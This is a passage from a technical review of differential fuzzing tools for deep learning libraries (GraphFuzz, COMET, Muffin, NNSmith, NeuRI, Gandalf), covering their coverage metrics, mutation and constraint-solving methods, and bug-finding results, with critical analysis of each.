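Both tools can test only what their seed models and rules supply. Audee's 25 functions include no attention layers, which are central to modern language models, and LEMON can insert only layers or sequences that preserve shape. *COMET* later estimated that the model generators before it covered at most 15.6 per cent of possible layer sequences.

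## 2021 to 2023: Measuring what the test models leave out

LEMON and Audee keep the models whose outputs differ more between libraries or contain more extreme numbers. Their scores don't account for which operators, data types or settings earlier models have used, so a search can spend hours on variations of the same few calls. *Graph-based Fuzz Testing for Deep Learning Inference Engines* (Luo, Chai and colleagues, 2020), presented at the 2021 International Conference on Software Engineering, describes GraphFuzz, a tool that aims for variety. It scores a collection of models by the operators, connections and settings it contains, and looks for models that add new ones.

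GraphFuzz tested MNN, a lightweight inference engine from Alibaba that runs trained networks but does not train them. MNN converts a TensorFlow model into its own format, merges or replaces some operators for speed, and runs the result. A test can therefore fail during conversion, during the run, or when GraphFuzz compares MNN's output with TensorFlow's. To pass the comparison, at least 99.9 per cent of the output numbers must lie within 0.1 per cent of TensorFlow's values. Unlike D_MAD, this rule does not require a true answer and does not let errors in opposite directions cancel.

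### GraphFuzz's five-part coverage score

GraphFuzz uses a list of blocks, each an operator or a small group of connected operators. The experiments used 50 operators and three groups. For every operator in the list, the tool computes five shares.

| Measure | What it counts for one operator | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Operator type | Whether the operator appears in any model | 1 |
| Input degree | Different numbers of incoming connections | Numbers the list allows |
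| Output degree | Different numbers of outgoing connections | Numbers the list allows |
| Single edge | Different operators that come directly after it | All operators in the list |
| Shapes and parameters | Distinct combinations of tensor shapes and parameter values | A maximum the tester sets |

Each measure is averaged over the operators, and operator-level coverage is the weighted mean of the five averages m₁ to m₅:

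OLC = (w₁m₁ + … + w₅m₅) / (w₁ + … + w₅).

All five weights were 1 in the experiments.

Luo and colleagues give an example with three small networks made from convolution, addition and ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. All three operators appear with every permitted number of inputs, so the first two measures are 100 per cent. Each operator may send its output to zero, one or two others. Convolution and addition each cover two of these cases and ReLU covers one, which gives five out of nine, or 55.6 per cent. Each operator has only one of three possible successors, which gives 33.3 per cent. The last measure allows at most ten combinations of shapes and parameters per operator. The three operators have two, three and one, an average of 20 per cent. The mean of the five figures is 61.8 per cent.

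That total depends heavily on the maximum. Luo and colleagues set it to 200 in their experiments. With that setting, the same three networks would score 1 per cent on shapes and parameters and 58.0 per cent overall. The first two measures also reach 100 per cent quickly. Convolution always takes one input, so a single network containing it is enough for a full score on both. If every operator in a list had only one permitted number of inputs, using each once would already give 40 points out of 100.

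GraphFuzz does not measure how much of MNN's code the models execute. Luo and colleagues reject code coverage for deep learning, citing earlier work in which one random input covered all the code. But that work measured coverage of only the short program that defines a network. Later measurements showed that coverage inside a library stays far below 100 per cent.

### Mutating the graph before filling it in

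LEMON alters finished networks, whereas GraphFuzz alters a graph before building a network from it. GraphFuzz generates a random directed graph of empty nodes, changes the graph, assigns a block to each node, and then works out shapes and parameters. It has six mutation rules.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Graph edge addition | Adds connections between nodes |
| Graph edge removal | Deletes connections |
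| Block node addition | Duplicates an operator inside a group |
| Block node removal | Deletes an operator and its connections from a group |
| Tensor shape mutation | Changes the shape of the network's input |
| Parameter mutation | Gives an operator different settings |

A rate r of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 controls the first four rules. For a graph of 15 nodes and a rate of 0.1, the tool rounds 1.5 up for edge addition and down for edge removal, so it inserts two connections or deletes one.

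When an operation such as addition combines two tensors, GraphFuzz cuts or pads one to match the other and converts its data type if necessary. For convolutions and pooling, it chooses the padding so that the output has the same height and width as the input. GraphFuzz can therefore use convolutions much more freely than LEMON, but only those that can preserve these dimensions. For a 3-by-3 filter that moves two pixels at a time, GraphFuzz's equations allow at most three rows of padding on each side. That is enough to preserve the height of an image with four rows, but an image with six rows would need four rows of padding on each side, so GraphFuzz cannot use this setting for it.

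*NNSmith* (2022), a paper on a tool that tests deep learning compilers, argues that this alignment substantially limits the variety of models. It describes GraphFuzz as always moving the filter one pixel at a time, which is stricter than Luo and colleagues' equations require. The difference is hard to settle because *NNSmith* had to re-implement the method without the original code. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) left GraphFuzz out of its comparison because the original code was unavailable.

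The re-implementation ran for four hours on each of two compilers, ONNXRuntime and TVM. It covered more branches in total than LEMON and triggered one crash in each compiler, while LEMON triggered none. But LEMON covered more branches that no other tool reached. *NNSmith* attributes this to LEMON's use of real networks, which contain patterns that random assembly seldom produces.

### Searching for untried operators

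GraphFuzz chooses its blocks by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node of the tree stands for an operator, and a path down from the root gives the blocks for a model. At every step, the search moves to the operator with the highest potential:

potential = v/n + e × √(ln N / n).

Here n is the number of visits to that operator, v the number of successes, and N the number of visits to the node above. The constant e, set to 1/√2, determines how strongly the search favours operators it has rarely tried. Suppose it has visited the node above 20 times. Convolution, with six successes in ten visits, has a potential of 0.99. Transpose, with one success in two visits, has 1.37, so the search chooses transpose despite its lower success rate. At the end of the path, the tool adds the lowest-coverage operator not already on it. It then builds and runs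 the models and updates the counts along the path.

Luo and colleagues call a result a success when MNN's output matches TensorFlow's. If v counts such successes, the search moves away from operators that keep failing, whereas LEMON favors disagreement. Moving away makes sense because repeats of the same failure are useless to a developer after the first report. For example, almost every model containing TopKV2, an operator that picks out the largest values, failed in MNN.

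The experiments compared random search with tree search, and tree search with and without the six mutation rules. Each variant generated 400 models, and Luo and colleagues averaged ten runs. These are the results for models of 15 blocks:

| Method | Operator-level coverage | Distinct failures | All failures | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with mutation | 71.8% | 21.7 | 201 | 3.4 |
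| Tree search without mutation | 69.7% | 19.5 | 118.9 | 4.5 |
| Tree search with mutation | 81.7% | 31.2 | 120.3 | 4.5 |

Tree search with mutation produced far fewer failures than random search but more distinct ones, as one would expect if it avoided operators already known to fail. It also took longer. It found 6.9 distinct failures per hour, compared with 6.4 for random search, and the rates were practically equal for five-block models. New failures get harder to find as a run goes on, so random search would probably not have kept up its rate for another hour. Still, much of tree search's advantage in the table comes from giving both methods the same number of models rather than the same amount of time.

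The evidence for the mutation rules is stronger. They raised the number of distinct failures from 19.5 to 31.2 in the same 4.5 hours. The 12-point rise in operator-level coverage is less informative, because the models without mutation could use only five input shapes, and one of the five coverage measures counts shapes.

In a separate run of about 1,000 models, GraphFuzz found more than 40 distinct failures. Luo and colleagues counted failures as distinct if they differed in operator, structure or error message, so developers had not necessarily confirmed each one as a bug. MNN's concatenation operator, which joins tensors end to end, lost some of the data when it received more than two inputs. MNN's sigmoid function returned 1 when its input was NaN, while TensorFlow's returned NaN. Sigmoid outputs normally lie between 0 and 1, so the result would look valid and hide an earlier error from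 anyone who checked only the final output.

### How much library code the models reached

Testers also want to know how much of a library's code their tests run, which operator-level coverage does not measure. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (2022) measured this for CRADLE, LEMON and Audee on MXNet and PyTorch, with 800 mutants each for LEMON and Audee. Code coverage was low for all three tools, especially in the code that implements the operators. It depended mainly on which published networks the tools started from, so mutation added little coverage.

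*Free Lunch for Testing* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by testing library functions one at a time. Its tool, FreeFuzz, calls each function with arguments collected from documentation, the library's own tests and published models. On TensorFlow 1.14, it covered about 20 per cent more code than LEMON. With arguments collected from models alone, it passed LEMON's coverage within 20 minutes, 75 times faster than LEMON. LEMON's whole networks were thus a slow way to execute code that much simpler tests could also reach.

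*COMET* still uses whole networks as tests but tries to vary the calls inside them. It measures that variety with three formulas, which also guide its search.

### COMET's three diversity formulas

*COMET* considers 59 layers. For each layer L, let d be the number of different dimension counts among the tensors it has received, t the number of data types and s the number of shapes. Let v be the number of different parameter values the layer has had. Finally, let q be the number of different ordered pairs of layers, one feeding the next, in all the models together. Then

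layer input diversity = Σ (d + t + s) / 766

layer parameter diversity = Σ v / 2,049

layer sequence diversity = q / 2,170

where the sums run over the 59 layers. The denominators are the numbers of possibilities that COMET recognises. It counts six data types and at most five shapes per layer, and at most five values for a numeric parameter.

In the small network that sorts cats, dogs and horses, the convolution receives one four-dimensional tensor of shape (1, 8, 8, 3) in float32. If a convolution accepts only four-dimensional tensors, it has 1 + 6 + 5, or 12, possible inputs, and the network covers three of them. A mutant that gives the convolution a 16-by-16-pixel picture in float16 adds a shape and a data type, which raises the coverage to five out of 12.

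Parameters work the same way. The number of filters is numeric and has five countable values, and Keras offers two padding settings for a convolution. A network with two filters and no padding covers two of these seven values.

For sequences, the network has three pairs: convolution to reshaping, reshaping to dense, and dense to softmax. Inserting batch normalisation after the convolution adds two more, convolution to batch normalisation and batch normalisation to reshaping. Seed and mutant together cover five of the 2,170 pairs in COMET's total, which excludes more than a third of the 3,481 (59 × 59) conceivable pairs.

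The first formula adds its three counts, so it does not measure how many combinations were tested. Six data types and five shapes make 30 combinations, but a tester can collect all 11 points with six well-chosen tensors. A tool can therefore get a full score for a convolution layer and still miss a bug that appears only when the layer receives float16 numbers in one particular shape. GraphFuzz's fifth measure does count combinations, but its total depends even more on the maximum that the tester picks.

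### Eight mutation rules and the constraints on tensors

COMET has eight mutation rules, which it uses to increase the three kinds of diversity.

| What the rules vary | Possible change to the small network |
|---|---|
| Layer inputs | Give the convolution a larger picture or a different data type |
| Parameter values | Change the convolution from two filters to five |
| Layer sequences | Put a pooling layer between the convolution and the reshaping step |

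Mu and colleagues list COMET's main additions to LEMON's repertoire as changes to tensors, changes to parameters and the use of outliers. The only layer setting LEMON could vary was the activation function, and LEMON's shape condition ruled out the pooling layer in the last row.

Without that condition, pooling shrinks the tensor and the dense layer can no longer accept it. COMET therefore applies its constraints on the tensors each layer accepts, and repairs a mutant where it can. Mu and colleagues ran a modified version of COMET in which the rules that change shapes and dimensions insert padding or flattening layers to make a tensor fit.

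These repair layers also test the library. One of the inserted padding layers failed to allocate memory in MindSpore while the equivalent PyTorch model ran normally, and the developers confirmed the bug. But a repair layer also separates two layers that would otherwise be adjacent. Code that handles a convolution followed directly by pooling, for example by merging the two, will not run if there is padding between them.

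Such rules also do not always produce legal mutants. Mu and colleagues applied mutation rules one at a time to 23 models and found that 36.3 per cent of the mutants with changed parameters were illegal, the highest rate for any rule. The rate was 26.7 per cent for changes to the number of dimensions and 15.9 per cent for changes to shape, which tied for the lowest. The rules for dimensions and shapes were also slow, taking about 1,840 seconds on average, while every other single rule took less than 1,000.

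### Cutting a network from 782 layers to 41

Large published networks repeat the same operations. An image classifier may call the same convolution dozens of times with the same settings and the same kind of tensor. Calls after the first add nothing to COMET's diversity scores, but every mutant has to execute them. In *NNSmith*'s experiments, LEMON was up to 103 times slower than the paper's own tool because real networks require so much computation.

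COMET uses model synthesis to build a smaller seed model that keeps the variety of layer calls but leaves out the repetition. This reduces InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, from 782 layers to 41. The tool can then make and run many more mutants in the same time.

Differential testing does not need the smaller network to classify anything correctly, but some bugs may depend on the layers that synthesis removes. Rounding errors and memory use both accumulate over hundreds of layers. The 41-layer version is also not a network that anyone uses, so Pham and colleagues' argument that published networks expose the bugs users will meet only partly applies to it.

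### A score that is half diversity and half branch coverage

COMET's guidance score gives half its weight to input diversity and half to the share of library branches that the models execute. A branch is one of the paths the code can take at a decision, such as the path for an even filter size. A search guided only by diversity could collect parameter values that all run the same lines, but branch coverage does not increase when new values run code that is already covered.

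Although the score weights diversity and branch coverage equally, the one that changes more has most of the influence unless a tester rescales them. For example, if a mutant raises diversity by one percentage point and branch coverage by 0.1, the score rises by 0.55, of which 0.5 comes from diversity. Over COMET's runs, diversity changed much more than branch coverage. Measuring branches in a deep learning library is also resource-intensive, which is why *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* measured only two libraries.

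To choose mutation rules, COMET uses the same Metropolis–Hastings scheme as LEMON, including the redraw after a refusal, but sets p to 0.4 instead of 0.08. A move from the best of its eight rules to the worst has a 2.8 per cent chance of acceptance (0.6⁷), against 40 per cent for the equivalent move in LEMON. If the ranking stays fixed, the formula for LEMON's long-run shares gives these values for COMET:

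| Rank of rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices | 26.8% | 22.5% | 17.2% | 12.5% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 2.4% |

The best rule is thus chosen 11 times as often as the worst, while in LEMON the ratio was less than two. This preference is strong enough to steer the choice of rules, but it also makes early bad luck more harmful. A rule that falls to last place is tried only about once in 41 mutants, so it may take a long time to discover that its first few failures were accidental.

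### Six hours on TensorFlow

*COMET* compares the tools over six hours of testing. It measures code coverage by counting the branches in selected TensorFlow modules. Muffin, one of the tools compared, assembles models from templates instead of mutating published ones.

| Test models | TensorFlow branches covered | Points above the seed models |
|---|---|---|
| Seed models without mutation | 12.0% | – |
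| LEMON | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Muffin | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| COMET | 19.4% | 7.4 |

LEMON's half-point gain in coverage fits the finding that its coverage depends mainly on its seed models. In six hours of copying layers, swapping them and adding noise to their weights, LEMON made TensorFlow execute hardly any code that the original networks had not already used.

COMET's lead in input diversity is much larger:

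| Measure | Best earlier generator | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Layer inputs | 34.1% (about 261 of 766) | 69.7% (about 534) |
| Parameter values | 25.9% (about 531 of 2,049) | 50.2% (about 1,029) |
| Layer sequences | 15.6% (about 339 of 2,170) | 39.0% (about 846) |

Input diversity roughly doubled, and for sequences it rose two and a half times, but branch coverage rose by only 3.4 percentage points over Muffin's, or about a fifth. A convolution with five filters mostly runs the same lines of code as one with two, so more varied input reaches new branches only where the library treats a new value as a special case.

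### Six data types that are really four

The diversity percentages have partly arbitrary denominators, so they are not shares of everything a programmer could do with a layer. Keras accepts any positive whole number of filters, but COMET's score for that setting reaches its maximum after five values. A tool that has tried 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 therefore scores the same as one that has tried 1, 7, 64, 1,000 and 4,096, although the second set is more likely to reach code for unusual sizes, where Audee's results suggest that bugs are common. If the limit were 50 values instead of five, COMET's 50.2 per cent would be much lower for the same tests.

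COMET's count of six data types includes two duplicates. It lists both half and float16, and both double and float64, but the source code of TensorFlow (2015) defines half as another name for float16 and double as another name for float64. TensorFlow's *Public API for tf._api.v2.dtypes namespace* describes the two names in each pair in identical words. The six names therefore cover four of the 23 data types that the source code lists, which include whole numbers, complex numbers and text.

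If all 59 layers have six entries for data types, 118 of the 766 possible inputs are duplicates, and the true total is 648. The effect on the results depends on which name a tool records. TensorFlow labels a tensor float16 even if the programmer specified half, so a tool that records TensorFlow's label can never count half or double as covered, and its score cannot exceed 84.6 per cent. In that case, COMET's 534 inputs would be 82.4 per cent of the 648 distinct inputs and the earlier tools' 261 would be 40.3 per cent, with the ratio between them unchanged.

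A tool that records the requested name gets double credit for aliases. In the extreme case, where COMET collected all 118 duplicates and the earlier tools none, COMET's corrected score would be 416 out of 648, or 64.2 per cent, against 40.3 per cent. It would still lead by a factor of 1.6, down from two. The aliases do not affect its scores for parameters and sequences. The comparison between tools is therefore more reliable than the percentages, which are a poor measure of how much remains untested.

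### Why four-fifths of the branches stay unreached

*COMET* also examined branches that its models had failed to reach, and found that no improvement in the search would reach some of them. It builds its models from Keras layers, and Keras hides many of TensorFlow's low-level operators. If no layer calls an operator, no arrangement of layers can reach it, whatever the inputs. Nor can the models test an option that a TensorFlow operator offers but the Keras layer does not pass on.

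A good deal of other library code cannot be called through any model because it has nothing to do with computing a network's output. *NNSmith* gives debugging and automatic performance tuning as examples, and reports that its tool covered 17.9 per cent of ONNXRuntime's branches and 18.6 per cent of TVM's. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* likewise found coverage especially low in general utilities and in code that depends on the computing environment.

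The highest coverage a Keras model could reach is therefore well below 100 per cent, but nobody knows how far below. COMET's 19.4 per cent would be most of what is possible if the maximum were 25 per cent, but better models could still add a lot if it were 60 per cent. According to *NNSmith*, importing TVM executes 4,015 of its branches before any test has begun. If TensorFlow behaves similarly, part of the seed models' 12.0 per cent comes from starting the library rather than testing it. For this reason, the gain over the seed models is a better basis for comparing mutation tools than total coverage.

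### New rules matter more than guidance

COMET differs from LEMON in its mutation rules, smaller seed models and guidance score, so comparing the two tools overall cannot show which of these helped. *COMET* therefore also reports tests of the tool with one part removed. The new mutation rules added about 6.4 points of branch coverage, and guided selection added about 1.1.

COMET would have reached about 13.0 per cent without its new rules, barely more than LEMON, and about 18.3 per cent without guided selection, still more than Muffin. The new rules, which expand what COMET can build, made nearly six times as much difference as guided selection, even though COMET's ranking influences selection far more strongly than LEMON's does. GraphFuzz's results support the same conclusion once one allows for the extra time its tree search took.

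A possible reason is that when at least two-thirds of the parameter values are still untried, almost any legal mutant with a new shape, setting or neighbouring layer adds coverage. Guidance would help more later in a run, when most random changes repeat old ones. Six hours may have been too short to reach that stage, since COMET finished with about half the parameter values and three-fifths of the layer pairs still untried.

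### Thirty-two bugs

COMET found 32 new bugs in eight libraries, including TensorFlow and MXNet. Developers confirmed 21 of them, about two-thirds, and had fixed seven of those. They confirmed fewer than a third of the bugs reported by LEMON and Audee, but some of those reports were for libraries that were already winding down.

*COMET* reports that 18 of the 21 confirmed bugs needed a specific layer input, parameter value or layer sequence, although its table marks only 17. This is the most direct support for aiming at diversity, since a tool that never varies a setting cannot find a bug that depends on it. The high proportion is unsurprising, however, because a tool built to vary inputs, parameters and sequences will mostly find bugs that depend on them. Only the bugs that need a particular sequence require a test network of at least two layers, while a tester could in principle trigger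 the others by calling a single layer with the right tensor or setting.

Mu and colleagues later ran COMET on their 23 models, with newer libraries. It reported 320 crashes, seven NaN results and no inconsistencies. Manual inspection reduced the crashes to six distinct ones, and developers confirmed three of them. The NaN results led to four bug reports, all confirmed. COMET's score is higher when models differ from each other, but it doesn't measure whether their failures differ, and someone had to inspect more than 50 crashes on average for each distinct one.

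## 2022 to 2025: Assembling test models from parts

COMET gained most from rules that let it build models its predecessors could not. Several later tools build new models by picking operators one at a time and connecting them, without starting from a published network, so they aren't limited to existing layouts. The difficulty is making the operators fit together. A library rejects a badly joined model before running most of the code under test, so a tool that connected operators without checking that they fit would mostly test the library's error handling.

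### Replacing one layer

Three layers of the small network for cats, dogs and horses show the problem: the convolution, the reshaping layer and the dense layer. Suppose a tester replaces the convolution with average pooling over separate windows of 2 by 2 pixels. Pooling keeps the picture's three colour channels and halves its height and width from eight to four, so the output has the shape (1, 4, 4, 3) and the reshaping layer produces a row of 48 numbers. The dense layer has weights for 72 numbers, so the library stops with an error.

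The quickest repair is to pad the row of 48 numbers with 24 zeros, because the dense layer needs 72 and reshaping alone cannot add any. The model then runs, but a third of the dense layer's weights multiply zeros, so a fault in how the library uses those weights would not show.

Repairs can also hide bugs in other ways. *NNSmith* describes a model that crashed TVM by adding a tensor of shape (1, 1, 48) to a convolution's output of shape (1, 2, 1, 48). Libraries allow this addition and stretch the smaller tensor to fit. The crash does not occur if the convolution's output has 49 columns and is sliced to 48 before the addition, which is how GraphFuzz joins mismatched tensors.

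### A random graph filled with layers

Gu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Muffin*, accept such repairs so that they can choose a model's structure freely. Their tool first generates a graph of empty nodes. Half of its models are chains in which a layer may also send its output to layers beyond the next one, and the other half join up to five small graphs, called cells. Both patterns come from research on automated network design. Gu and colleagues chose them because an unrestricted random graph may be too simple or too complicated to resemble networks in use.

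Muffin then goes through the graph from input to output and assigns a layer to each node. A node with one incoming connection gets a layer that takes one tensor, and a node with several gets a merging layer such as addition. Reshaping layers give tensors a common shape before merging and fit the last layer's output to the task.

When choosing layers, Muffin gives a layer it has already used c times a weight of 1/(c + 1), which favors less-used layers. LEMON uses the same formula to pick seed models. Test results do not affect Muffin's choice. Muffin used 58 of its 59 available layers this way, while LEMON used 21. However, Muffin's models did not reach most of TensorFlow's branches in *COMET*'s measurements.

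### Checking the loss and the gradients

Muffin also tests training, which CRADLE did not. It avoids layers that are random by design and compares libraries at three stages of a training step. The forward stage computes the output, and the next stage computes the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The backward stage works from the last layer to the first and computes gradients, which indicate how the loss would change if each weight changed.

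At each layer, Muffin takes the largest absolute difference between corresponding numbers in two libraries. It reports an inconsistency if this exceeds 0.15 while the difference at every preceding layer is below 0.00001. It would report a difference that jumps from 0.000002 to 0.4 in one layer, but not one that grows from 0.000002 to 0.01 and then to 0.4, because no single layer takes it past both thresholds. The rule avoids attributing an error to a layer when it came from an earlier one, but it misses errors that build up gradually.

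Gu and colleagues generated 300 models and ran them on TensorFlow 2.0.0 and the last releases of CNTK and Theano. They counted 39 new bugs: 21 crashes, 12 bugs affecting the forward stage, three affecting the gradients, two affecting the loss, and one NaN bug. Four were in TensorFlow and the rest were in CNTK and Theano. TensorFlow's developers confirmed one, in the library's binary cross-entropy loss function. When a model predicted 0 and the target was almost 1, TensorFlow returned 15.33 while the other two libraries returned 15.94, because TensorFlow applied a small protective constant redundantly.

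In one of the gradient bugs, Theano passes the gradient back through ReLU when the input is exactly zero, while TensorFlow and CNTK do not. The outputs are identical, so only a check on gradients could find this. It may not be a bug, since ReLU has no single slope at zero and either convention is defensible. Gu and colleagues say that unclear specifications caused some of their findings. For example, when several numbers tie for the largest in a pooling window, Theano sends the gradient to all of them and the other libraries send it to one.

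Gu and colleagues also built a variant of Muffin that tests one layer at a time. Whole models exposed 30 suspect layers and single-layer tests exposed 27, counting each library and training stage separately. Thirteen turned up only with whole models and nine only with single-layer tests. Gu and colleagues argue that unit tests are not enough because some disagreements need special inputs, such as tied values, which are hard to find among all possible tensors. Earlier layers in a model can produce these inputs. ReLU, for example, creates ties by turning every negative number into zero. But the single-layer tests also caught layers that whole models missed, which supports their more modest conclusion that generated models supplement unit tests.

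### Letting a solver choose the settings

NNSmith avoids repair layers by choosing settings that fit from the start. For each operator, someone writes down the conditions on its inputs and a formula for its output shape. For pooling on a picture with i rows, a window of k rows, p rows of padding on each side and a step of s rows, these are

k ≤ i + 2p

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where o is the number of output rows and the brackets mean rounding down. The same formulas apply to columns.

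In the three-layer example, the pooling layer must supply 72 numbers over three channels, so its output rows times its columns must equal 24. No square window with equal steps and padding can do this, because 24 is not a square number. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can find a window of 3 rows by 5 columns that moves one pixel at a time. The output then has 6 rows and 4 columns, which gives 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 numbers. If the dense layer's size is also left open, the solver could set it to 48 and keep the original 2-by-2 window.

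NNSmith picks operators at random, without a guidance score, and adds one only if the solver finds a solution for the whole graph. It can attach the new operator after an existing one, or before one in place of an open input. For 59 of the 73 operators, the conditions take four lines of code or fewer.

But solvers tend to return the smallest allowed values. If a tensor's sides must be at least 1, they will usually all be 1, and the TVM crash does not occur if the second tensor has the shape (1, 1, 1). So once the graph is complete, NNSmith adds constraints that put each setting in a randomly chosen range, such as 2 to 3, 4 to 7 or 8 to 15. If the solver cannot satisfy all the added constraints, NNSmith drops half of them at random and tries again. The added constraints raised total branch coverage by at most 2.3 per cent, but they doubled the number of distinct operator calls in the models.

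### Steering away from invalid numbers

With PyTorch's usual random weights, 56.8 per cent of NNSmith's 20-operator models produced a NaN or infinity somewhere. If two libraries both output NaN, their results match even if something else has gone wrong. A NaN or infinity in the middle of a model can also disappear before the output and cause two correct libraries to give different results.

NNSmith searches for inputs that avoid NaNs, whereas Audee searched for inputs that cause them. Each risky operator has a penalty that is zero when its input is safe. For a square root, the penalty is the sum of max(−x, 0) over all its inputs x, so an input of −2 has a penalty of 2, which falls to zero as the input rises to zero. If the −2 came from earlier layers, NNSmith uses gradients to adjust their weights and the model's input. For models of ten operators, this search succeeded 98 per cent of the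 time and took 3.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 83 milliseconds to generate the model.

The search has a drawback that *NNSmith* does not discuss. A tool that keeps NaNs out of its models cannot find bugs like the one GraphFuzz found in MNN, whose sigmoid turned NaN into an ordinary-looking 1.

NNSmith found 72 new bugs, of which 55 were crashes and 17 were wrong results. Forty were in TVM, and ten were in the PyTorch code that NNSmith used to export its models. One wrong result came from a formula that divided a number by i, rounded down and multiplied by i again. TVM removed both the division and the multiplication, so for the number 7 and an i of 2, it returned 7 instead of 6. According to the paper's analysis, LEMON's and GraphFuzz's methods could not have triggered 49 of the 72 bugs. Most of the 72 bugs were in compilers, so the total is not directly comparable with Muffin's.

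### Inferring the conditions from recorded calls

After a year of development, NNSmith supported about 60 operators, while PyTorch offers more than 2,000. *NeuRI* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) therefore infers the conditions automatically, from recorded calls that PyTorch's and TensorFlow's own tests make. *Free Lunch for Testing* had instead reused recorded calls directly as tests.

Suppose one recorded pooling call has an input of i = 3 rows, a window of k = 2, no padding and a step of 1, and returns 2 rows. The formulas k, i − 1 and i − k + 1 all give the correct output size. NeuRI makes more examples by adding one to some of the numbers and running the call again. An input of 4 rows with a window of 2 returns 3 rows, which rules out k. An input of 4 rows with a window of 3 returns 2, which rules out i − 1. NeuRI also swaps the original input size and window, and the library raises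 an error for the resulting input of 2 rows and window of 3, which suggests that the window must not exceed the input.

The tool tries formulas with up to five arithmetic operations, just enough for the full pooling formula. It accepts a formula for the output shape if the formula fits every valid call. The input conditions must accept every valid call and together reject every invalid one. In PyTorch, NeuRI inferred rules for 620 of the 681 functions with usable records. With the correct pooling rule, NeuRI could give the solver the same problem as NNSmith and get the same 3-by-5 window.

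A formula that NeuRI infers can fit all the records and still be wrong. For one form of three-dimensional pooling, the correct number of output rows was (i + 2p)/k, rounded down, where i is the number of input rows, p is the padding and k is the window size. NeuRI instead inferred i/k + min(1, p). With 8 input rows, a window of 4 and padding of 2, both formulas give 3. With padding of 1, the correct answer is 2, but the inferred formula gives 3. The wrong formula caused no invalid models in four hours of testing, because solvers often choose zero padding, where the two formulas agree.

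If NeuRI finds no rule, it can still insert an operator exactly as recorded, as long as the model already contains a tensor of the recorded shape and data type. In the three-layer example, it would need a recorded pooling call that takes a (1, 8, 8, 3) tensor and returns 72 numbers. Without one, it would have to try a different operator.

NeuRI runs each model twice in the same library, once operator by operator and once after compilation, and compares the results. If the uncompiled run raises an error, the tool discards the model. A wrong rule therefore wastes time but doesn't cause a false alarm. However, NeuRI also discards any legal model that the library wrongly rejects in the uncompiled run.

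In four months, the team reported 100 new bugs, 85 in PyTorch and 15 in TensorFlow. They stopped reporting to TensorFlow because its developers had confirmed 14 of the 15 bugs but fixed none within a month. Twenty-four of the 100 bugs were by-products, such as crashes from the altered single calls. Of the 62 PyTorch bugs that came from assembled models, 39 needed more than one operator to trigger.

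Seventeen of those 62 appeared only with shapes or settings that the solver chose from inferred rules. One was a compiler failure in a histogram function, triggered by an input of shape (5, 6), which none of the function's six recorded calls had. Yet using recorded calls and inferred rules together covered only 1.3 to 2.2 per cent more branches than using either alone, so the rules would have seemed barely useful if judged by code coverage.

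Liu and colleagues also report that in four hours on TensorFlow, NeuRI ran 108,572 valid tests and Muffin ran 302. The Muffin figure needs some care because they describe Muffin as a tool that mutates 11 published models, but Muffin's own evaluation used those models as seeds for LEMON.

### Neighbours taken from real projects

Gandalf, the tool in *Generation-based Differential Fuzzing for Deep Learning Libraries* (2023), collects pairs of adjacent operators from the libraries' example projects and from public code. It uses these pairs to build a grammar that specifies which operators may follow one another and which may begin or end a model. A generated model can therefore be new even though every pair of adjacent operators in it has appeared before. The grammar's definition covers the order of operators but not their sizes, so it would not by itself resolve the conflict between 48 and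 72.

Gandalf guides the choice among permitted neighbours with a deep Q-network, a small neural network that estimates the reward each possible next operator will bring. The reward depends on crashes, invalid numbers and the size of disagreements between libraries. To keep the search from settling on one pattern, Gandalf makes some choices at random, sometimes picks from the best few operators instead of the best one, and applies a large penalty when it keeps generating the same graphs.

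The paper compares this guidance with three alternatives inside the same tool, each with an hour per data set:

| Guidance | Images | Text | Speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 12 | 12 | 113 | 137 |
| Genetic search, as in Audee | 13 | 19 | 99 | 131 |
| Random choice | 9 | 5 | 49 | 63 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, as in LEMON | 7 | 10 | 11 | 28 |

The paper calls these results bugs, but the whole evaluation found only 50 distinct bugs, so the counts must include repeats. The deep Q-network's lead comes from speech models. Genetic search did better on images and text, so the more elaborate deep Q-network has little advantage. Both methods far outperformed random choice, which is stronger evidence for guidance than COMET's experiment gave. Part of that gap may still come from repeats, since the search is rewarded for the same kinds of failure that the table counts.

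Random choice also produced the most varied models in all three areas, measured by the number of operator changes needed to turn one model into another. Its models differed by an average of 4.2 changes, against 3.2 for the deep Q-network, but triggered fewer than half as many failures, so structural variety alone is evidently not enough to expose more failures.

### Making two libraries run the same model

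Gandalf uses 15 metamorphic relations to reduce false alarms. A metamorphic relation specifies how the output should respond to a change in the input, which helps when nobody knows the correct output. For example, sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). Gandalf's relations specify how to write one model in two libraries so that the outputs should match. Some involve copying the same starting weights into both versions, and others involve reordering a tensor's dimensions or adjusting settings.

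One relation concerns momentum in batch normalisation, which controls how quickly a running average follows new data. TensorFlow weights the old average by the momentum, while PyTorch weights the new value by it. With an old average of 10, a new value of 20 and a momentum of 0.9, TensorFlow computes 11 and PyTorch computes 19. Gandalf makes the two momentum values add up to 1, so PyTorch gets 0.1 and also computes 11.

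*Generation-based Differential Fuzzing for Deep Learning Libraries* reports false-alarm rates of 3.1 per cent for Gandalf and up to 58 per cent for earlier tools, the figure that Zhang and colleagues cite. The highest rate was Muffin's, although Gu and colleagues had found only one false alarm among their 19 distinct inconsistencies. The two teams may have counted differently. The paper treats differences between valid implementations as false alarms, while Gu and colleagues counted some differences due to unclear specifications as bugs.

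Gandalf's own false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Its published percentages are consistent with 32 cases, of which one was a false alarm and 18 were precision problems, where small rounding errors had accumulated. Someone who regards accumulated rounding as normal would count 19 false alarms out of 32, or 59 per cent.

### Taking working code apart

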